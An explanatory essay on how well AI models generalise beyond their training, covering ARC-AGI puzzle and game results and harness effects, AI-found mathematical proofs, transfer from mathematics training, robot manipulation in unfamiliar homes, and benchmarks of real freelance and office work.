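Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Then an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and it reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

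#### How new are the puzzles?

A model can't memorise the answers to hidden puzzles, but it can practise on similar ones. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the early o3's training. ARC Prize publishes the public puzzles for practice, but practising on them makes the hidden ones more familiar.

Models also pick up the puzzle format without deliberate practice. They receive the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize (2025) found a model naming the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it what colour each digit stood for. This suggests that its training data contained plenty of ARC material.

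In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, independent researcher Mithil Vakde describes a small network trained for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone, with no text. Its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. The network solved 44% of a public test set for ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% for ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Much of ARC-AGI-1 therefore requires solvers to combine familiar ideas in a new way for each puzzle.

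Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen fast. Contest entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. The winning score in 2025 was 24%. In the 2026 results, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

### Games without instructions

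ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to work these out by experimenting and then plan.

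The score reflects both success and efficiency, comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline, so a model that finishes every game by long trial and error scores less than 100%.

Charts often set the human baseline at 100% because people can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

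When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the provider adapter.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

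Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 96% figure comes from a run with the adapter and covers only the levels that Astra completed (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). ARC Prize found that Astra turned each strange game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. These rules are much closer to a world model than the patterns that Bhatia's network learned, and Astra worked them out during the game.

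In the December results, other models' scores also differ greatly between the two harnesses. In the table, the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from OpenAI's own tests on the public games, and the others are ARC Prize scores. The foundation's results page doesn't list which harness produced the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but it was presumably the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
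|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

### Model or harness?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% score was achieved by an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. Many news reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%. The article also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points higher.

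OpenAI had argued the opposite in July. After every move, the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, and its products preserve it too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material nearly tripled the model's score on the public games and cut its output to about a sixth.

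OpenAI has the better argument if the question is whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Testing a model without that memory is like testing the Delhi pupils without paper, when they could do the sums but not in their heads. The adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra still had to discover every rule itself.

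But a harness can give a model too much help. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report them along with the cost. The adapter meets these conditions.

Some other impressive results are harder to interpret because they come from the 25 public games, which anyone can study in advance. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and plan with it. They report about 99% with Claude models, but they also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% on the same games with Claude Opus 5, using an agent system it first built to speed up software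 for its chips. It compares this with a baseline of 30%, apparently the model's official score on the hidden games, so part of the difference may come from using different games. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones with the same harness. One contest entrant also told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard.

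A rough comparison of the scores in the table suggests that the model mattered more than the harness, though the harness also mattered a great deal. Preserving the reasoning added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added 49 points with the standard harness and 62 with reasoning preserved. These last two figures may be too low, because Astra's games were hidden and probably harder.

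The standard harness is useful for comparing companies, but it doesn't disadvantage all models equally. A model that is good at writing notes to itself loses less when its reasoning disappears. That may be why Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but falls slightly behind it with the adapter. For a buyer, the more relevant score is the one from a setup like their own.

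Smaller systems can also learn the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry based on an openly available model that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its guesses with short sequences of moves, then records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files it can read later. It scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard without being trained on the test games. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6% in the final results, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

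In the about five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's result, companies could have built thousands of similar games and trained models on them, and outsiders can't check whether they did. Such training would make the general style of game familiar and teach a model to experiment first, but the model would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game.

The games are also much simpler than most unfamiliar situations in life. ARC Prize says they have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". The same action in the same position always has the same effect, and the goal doesn't change partway through. The foundation said at launch, and again in September, that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will measure whether systems can come up with new ideas.

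### Unsolved problems

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Two of the proofs from 2026 are especially good evidence that models can solve problems unlike their training data, because generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to find them.

OpenAI's system proved, for the Navier–Stokes problem, that an initially smooth flow can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Faisal credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, to the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore better evidence of what AI can do by itself, because the Riemann proof depended on a person and a model together.

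A model's solution to an unsolved problem can be new even if some of the steps towards it were familiar. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the system still had to complete a proof nobody had finished.

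A new proof doesn't show that the type of problem was unfamiliar, because models have read a vast number of proofs and practised on many more. Bhatia's model also solved thousands of boards it had never seen, then failed on an easier one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a conventional program could solve all of Bhatia's boards, whereas nobody had a routine for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs are good evidence of original reasoning in mathematics, but weaker evidence of how models perform when the kind of task changes.

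By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but that same month it scored below the estimated human average on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, even with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI also mentions that it beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is only one success, and because the game is a sequel to a popular one, it's hard to say how unfamiliar the challenge was.

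#### What checking makes possible

Mathematics suits AI systems because a program can check a proof, which helps both in training and in the search for a solution. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to about a century of continuous work. Most attempts could fail harmlessly, since only one had to pass the check.

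Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent. With 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. This helps only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. Someone who asks for advice on a family quarrel and gets 10,000 replies, ten of them excellent, is hardly better off if they can't tell which ten. A surgeon or a negotiator also can't make thousands of attempts and keep the best one.

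Programming work is fairly easy to check, as in mathematics, because tests catch many errors, although they rarely show that a program does what its users need. Good simulators help with checking chip designs and solutions to some engineering problems. Work in teaching, management and much of medicine is harder to check, since results arrive late and depend on many other things.

Research includes some tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs, and others that it can't, such as deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents spent six days as independent researchers, each with a budget of $3,000. They read the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Reviewers rejected their papers.

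The proofs show that models can do more than repeat what they have read, but they don't measure how good a model's judgment is when there is nothing to check it against. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities in the proofs and in ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. Those abilities would be useful in almost any job, but many jobs lack the clear feedback that both settings provide.

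### Predicting performance in new conditions

Users can't write a secret test or find an unsolved problem for every task they have in mind, so they usually have to rely on scores from familiar tests. There is some evidence that these scores carry over to other tasks.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) tested many image-recognition models on images like their training data and on images that differed from it, such as newly collected photographs, satellite images from other years and wildlife pictures from cameras in new places. Models nearly always did worse on the unfamiliar images, but those that were more accurate on the familiar images tended to be more accurate on the unfamiliar ones too. Once rescaled, the results lay near a straight line.

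Models can all score lower on unfamiliar data and still keep the same ranking. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on familiar images and 50%, 63% and 78% on shifted ones. All three do worse on the shifted images, but choosing the best model on the familiar test would still give the best one for the new conditions.

The pattern was much weaker for some artificial distortions of images, and for finding tumours in tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data. Hospitals prepare and stain their samples differently, so one possible explanation for the tumour result is that some models relied on colours that were useful only in the original hospitals, while others relied on the shape of the cells. Both methods would do equally well on familiar samples.

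ARC Prize's results page lists 19 language model entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2, which consists of puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.89, so entries that did well on the puzzles usually also did well on the games. This is partly because newer models are better at both.

The scores were much harder to predict than the ranking. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. Different harnesses probably explain part of that contrast. Even so, someone who knew only the puzzle scores would have chosen the wrong model for the games and could not have predicted how poorly it would do.

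A familiar test is most likely to mislead when models can pass it by a method that stops working under new conditions. Finding the weakness in Bhatia's network, for example, required testing it on an easy board, and comparing more models on scrambled boards would not have revealed it.

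## Does training a model on one kind of task improve its other abilities?

A new flagship model usually beats the previous one at mathematics, programming and computer use. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which this would happen. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

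Training on one task has improved other abilities in some AI systems but not in others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained to predict loosely selected text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether a developer has improved one general ability or made many separate improvements. A new model that gains ten points on each of 20 benchmarks could be the result of either. Burnham notes that developers are spending heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which makes most sense if abilities have to be trained separately. But they might do that even if skills carried over well. The "Claudiness" of Anthropic's models is weaker evidence that abilities have to be trained separately.

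Training on one skill could also partly improve others. Suppose one unit of training raises the skill it targets by 1 point and every other skill by t points. If a developer trains a model for one unit on each of 20 skills, each skill rises by 1 + 19t points. That is 1 point if t is 0 and 20 points if t is 1. Even if t is only 0.1, each skill rises by 2.9 points, nearly triple the gain without transfer. To measure t, researchers have to train a model on one skill and test it on the others.

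### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. The model is openly available and had not yet had instruction training. Some copies learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions that ended in the right answer. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

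The table gives percentage scores for the original model, the imitation copy that did best at mathematics, and the reinforcement learning copy.

| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
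| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at mathematics. But reinforcement learning raised all eight other scores, while imitation lowered six of them.

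Reinforcement learning probably transfers better than imitation because it strengthens solutions the model can already produce, whereas imitation pushes the model towards somebody else's wording at every step. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word probabilities much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, its changes mostly affected words that connect an argument, such as "but" and "so". They also examined more than 20 reasoning models from other developers. Those trained with reinforcement learning again transferred better, although the models differed in many other ways.

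Some of the gains are too large to be improvements in reasoning. The planning score rose by more than 50 points in both copies, including the one that got worse at most other things. A model without instruction training can score badly just because it gives its answers in the wrong format, and almost any further training may fix that. These gains also distort Huan and colleagues' summary measure, the "transferability index", which divides a model's relative improvement elsewhere by its relative improvement in mathematics. A second imitation copy, which had hardly improved at mathematics, scored 742 on this index for other kinds of reasoning, nearly all of it from the planning test. The reinforcement learning copy scored 80.

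*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) makes it easier to separate the two effects. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on competition problems of a different kind. The original model got 13% right, largely because it ignored the required answer format. Imitation raised this to 55%, partly by teaching the format, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The last ten points are much better evidence of transfer than the first 42, and they are consistent with Huan and colleagues' findings about which kind of training transfers.

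### Which skills help which?

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning. It reports the minimum accuracy that its method can guarantee, which is lower than a model's actual score. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed minimum in all three other subjects, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on the other subjects did little to raise the minimum in mathematics, and training on database queries lowered it by 4 points.

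*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) examines whether training on tasks with checkable answers makes a model better at open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, a question that matters more for everyday use. The researchers trained small models on either mathematics problems or chat requests. The reward came from either an automatic check of the answer or a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of replies.

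Chat training with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training didn't improve chat. Models improved at open-ended tasks only with a reward model, and they improved more when the practice requests were more open-ended. With an automatic check, progress levelled off whatever the requests were.

The chat result is probably weaker evidence for the deep world than it first appears, because chatting can hardly have taught the models mathematics. More probably, they had already learned the mathematics from text, and almost any sensible reinforcement learning would have taught them to use it. The paper's stated subject is what training "elicits" from a model. If this explanation is right, experiments like these mostly measure how well training brings out abilities that a model already has. They are weaker evidence about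 whether a company that spends a year teaching a model something new will also improve its other skills. A better test would start with a skill that the model could not have learned from text.

### The two students

Companies train their flagship models far more intensively than these small ones. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, discussed the effects of this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever was puzzled that models could pass very hard tests and still make silly mistakes. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He suspected that developers design training tasks that resemble the benchmarks because they want good scores on release day.

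Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best competitors. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said the models are a more extreme case than the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

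The comparison is convincing evidence that students with equal scores can differ in talent. Suppose a contest score is the sum of talent and the benefit of practice, and both students score 90. If practice contributed 60 points to the first student's score and 20 to the second's, talent contributed 30 and 70. An employer who needs talent for some other kind of work should hire the second student. For the same reason, Chollet argues for measuring how efficiently a system learns.

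But the second student could have the better career just because they had 9,900 more hours for other things, such as working on real software, so the example doesn't show that the extra practice harmed the first student. AI developers face much less of a trade-off because they can train one model on contests, contracts and chemistry. Such a model is more like a person who has practised for 10,000 hours in each of several hundred subjects, and nobody knows how that person's career would go.

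Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. Patel also suggested that text prediction might amount to 10,000 hours of free practice in everything people write about. Sutskever doubted that text prediction has any human equivalent. He said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply.

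The analogy is not exact. It implies that a model trained on only one subject would not improve at others, but the copy that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics did, though only slightly on some tests. Sutskever's broader claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" also no longer seems to hold in at least one area. Ten months after he made it, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most human testers. The analogy also overstates how well people generalise, since experiments on chess lessons and memory training found almost no far transfer.

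### Walking and hammering

Developers can give a model extensive practice only at things they can reproduce in training. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) argues that this limit explains much of the unevenness in what AI can do. The robotics concept is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how well a skill works in simulation and in reality.

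The gap between simulation and reality is small for walking. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, gathered years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours, and its real robot then walked without any adjustments. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later Figure controller that learned in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Their properties varied widely and at random, so the controller had to cope with many different conditions instead of relying on one inexact simulation.

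The gap between simulation and reality is larger for hammering than for walking. Brian Machado, the head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, explains that walking is easy to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer shifts in the hand, so a simulator has to get all the forces and friction right. If it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulator. Lee illustrates this with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand that learned by trial and error held its hammer awkwardly, while one that also learned from human demonstrations held it more naturally. Lee's clip doesn't show anyone trying the awkward grip on a real robot.

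For tasks like hammering, companies have to pay people to steer robots or demonstrate the work, or deploy unreliable robots and let them improve through use. Both approaches are much slower and more expensive than simulation.

Lee groups mathematics and programming with walking. A programming language has the same rules in training as at work, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that has passed an automatic checker. Most office work is more like hammering because it involves other people, whose reactions nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore doubts the common prediction that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

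This is a good explanation of why models improved so much more at mathematics than at, say, selling. But most jobs contain both kinds of task. Programmers must find out what their customers want, and lawyers spend a lot of time on documents that a model could practise with. A simulation of people may also be useful even if it isn't accurate. The reward model in *Where and What to Reward?* is a crude stand-in for a human reader, and training with it improved open-ended replies. But the study involved no human subjects, so it doesn't show how large the improvement would be for real readers.

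### Training on nearly everything

Poor transfer would matter less if developers could train models on almost every situation that comes up. Burnham quotes Steve Newman, who calls it a trillion-dollar question how far companies can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution". Burnham sees no limit in principle to this approach. If transfer is poor, though, developers would have to pay for every percentage point of improvement, so progress would continue only as long as the investment did.

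The amount of training material needed for wide coverage depends on how many rare situations there are. Suppose that half the problems in a job belong to 100 common types, and the other half are spread evenly over 100,000 rare types. A developer who prepares one set of training material for each common type has covered half the work. Covering 90% requires another 80,000 sets. If each of those sets also prepared the model for nine similar types, 8,000 would be enough. Wide coverage and transfer are therefore complementary, because better transfer reduces the number of sets that wide coverage requires.

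Researchers can measure this with robots by counting how many homes a robot trains in before it can work in a new one.

### Robots and Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so we find it hard, but that doesn't necessarily make it hard for a machine.

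The pattern is still visible in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and most of them usually played the right tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across all the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

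These failures happened in a simulator, so the models struggled with dishes even without having to transfer skills to the real world. The sim-to-real gap therefore can't be the only reason handling objects is difficult, though it may be why the models had learned so little about handling them beforehand.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 test that compared four leading language models with specialised robot models. The language models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. The model succeeded after it was given a hint to use the handles.

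#### Free skills and paid-for skills

Some ability to control robots seems to come from other kinds of training. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra for its skill with computers, including 3D modelling. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that people then tried it on robot arms, and that it briefly topped a robot benchmark, ahead of specialised models. It needed seconds of reasoning between movements, which is too slow for most real work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much robot data it was trained on.

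Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings across 21 language models (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). These models control robots by writing code, which may explain the correlation, although newer models are also better at both.

Some models do much better with robots than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than predicted, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Also accounting for general capability barely reduces either gap. Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than the previous Gemini, but its robot rating rose only 70 points and stayed close to the prediction.

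Playground believes that some companies have started training their models specifically for robots, but admits that public results can't confirm this. If it is right, the trend line roughly shows how much robot skill models gain from general progress, and a model's distance above the line shows how much a company can add through robot-specific training. On real robots, the top language model still completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark, and each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115.

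#### Homes the robot has never seen

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, reported in December 2025 that its latest model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks, but only after extra training. Its earlier model, π0.5, had instead been tested on simple chores in homes that were not in its training data.

*π0.5* (2025), the paper on the model, describes an experiment on how much variety such a robot needs in its training data. The researchers trained versions on data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of examples the same so that only the variety changed. Performance in unfamiliar rooms generally rose with the number of locations. On chores like putting dishes in a sink, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes.

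Versions trained only on the mobile robots' chores in homes did much worse than the full version, even with practice in the test homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own account, reports success rates after removing particular sources of data. With all the data, the robot succeeded 94% of the time at moving unfamiliar kinds of object into a drawer. This fell to 74% without pictures and text from the web, and to 31% without data from stationary robots in other homes. On ordinary cleaning tasks, removing the web data made almost no difference (82% instead of 83%). So the web data, which contains no robot movements, helped mainly by letting the robot recognise things it had never handled.

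These rates are for single steps, such as putting away one object. If each step succeeded 83% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would put away five objects without a failure only 39% of the time.

Figure used a stricter standard for its model Helix 2.5 in September 2026. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots got no partial credit, so they had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living room task, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. A robot would have to succeed with about 96% of individual toys to finish a 14-toy room 56% of the time, but few households would want a robot that leaves nearly half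 its chores unfinished.

Figure ran this test itself, and its robots had practised all three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. There is less evidence on new tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports "first signs" that a model can recombine its skills to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and to fold laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data.

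Figure's comparison of two versions of the model is better evidence about transfer than the 56% alone. The second version had the same design and the same practice at the three chores, but had not first learned from Figure's huge collection of data on human behaviour. It completed only 9% of its trials. None of the chores made up more than 1.9% of that collection, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Most of the improvement therefore probably came from data about people doing other things.

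## How well do models that excel on tests do real jobs?

Clients send back a logo in the wrong file format or a report with one serious mistake, much as Figure gave its robots no credit for a half-tidied room. Exams give marks for each question, so a high score doesn't show how often a model would finish a whole job to a client's standard. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this by giving AI agents the kind of work people are paid to do. The best scores range from 21% to 74%, partly because the groups define success differently.

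### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

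Three people judge whether the agent's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried scoring each requirement separately, but a design could meet every requirement and still look amateurish.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers did recheck every piece of work that the judges passed.

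In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, making up only 1.2% of the total price. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly at editing audio, making images, writing reports and building interactive charts.

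By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 earned this score on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes in 240 projects, so the testers presumably finished the rest.

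Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, lists newer scores of 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1. Those percentages correspond to 51, 50 and 43 projects, so the top two models are one project apart.

Better working conditions may explain some of the rise. The first agents had an hour and, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, at most $30 per project. The agents tested in July had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety hasn't yet measured how much each change contributed. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only about 4% even after the testers improved the software and extended the time limit, so the models have probably improved a lot too.

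### Detailed briefs and vague ones

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%. At the time, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%.

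GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 337 words per request in GDPval's public set. The paper's own benchmark, also called DAYJOB, has 130 tasks. Its requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in the public finance tasks. The shortest is one sentence asking for a document about a case for a hospital meeting on deaths and complications. The agent has to work out the rest from a folder of about 20 files, some irrelevant or out of date.

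In one task, a colleague wants to send a new client the first reports on an investment fund and asks whether anything should stop them going out that day. The request doesn't mention any problem. But one screenshot in the folder quotes a share price in South African cents, and somebody has entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, typically around 50, on a list written by experts. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median of the 30 model configurations passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

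DAYJOB's use of an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is a possible weakness. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the freelance projects, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, although human judges had passed only 6.25%. DAYJOB's judge has an easier task because it checks narrow statements, such as whether a figure is within a given range, rather than deciding whether a client would like an animation. It might still favour models from its own developer, Anthropic, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 finished behind GPT-6 Astra in both fields.

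### When 65% is a fail

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores the work by the share of listed requirements it meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

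Two models can both average 65% and finish very different amounts of work. Suppose there are ten tasks with 20 requirements each. One model meets 13 requirements on every task, so it scores 65% but finishes none of them. Another meets all 20 on six tasks, ten on the seventh and none on the rest, so it also scores 65% but finishes six tasks.

Small failure rates compound here, as they did in the robots' chores. If a model meets each of 50 requirements 97% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 50 in about 22% of its attempts (0.97^50). This is close to the best pass rates on DAYJOB.

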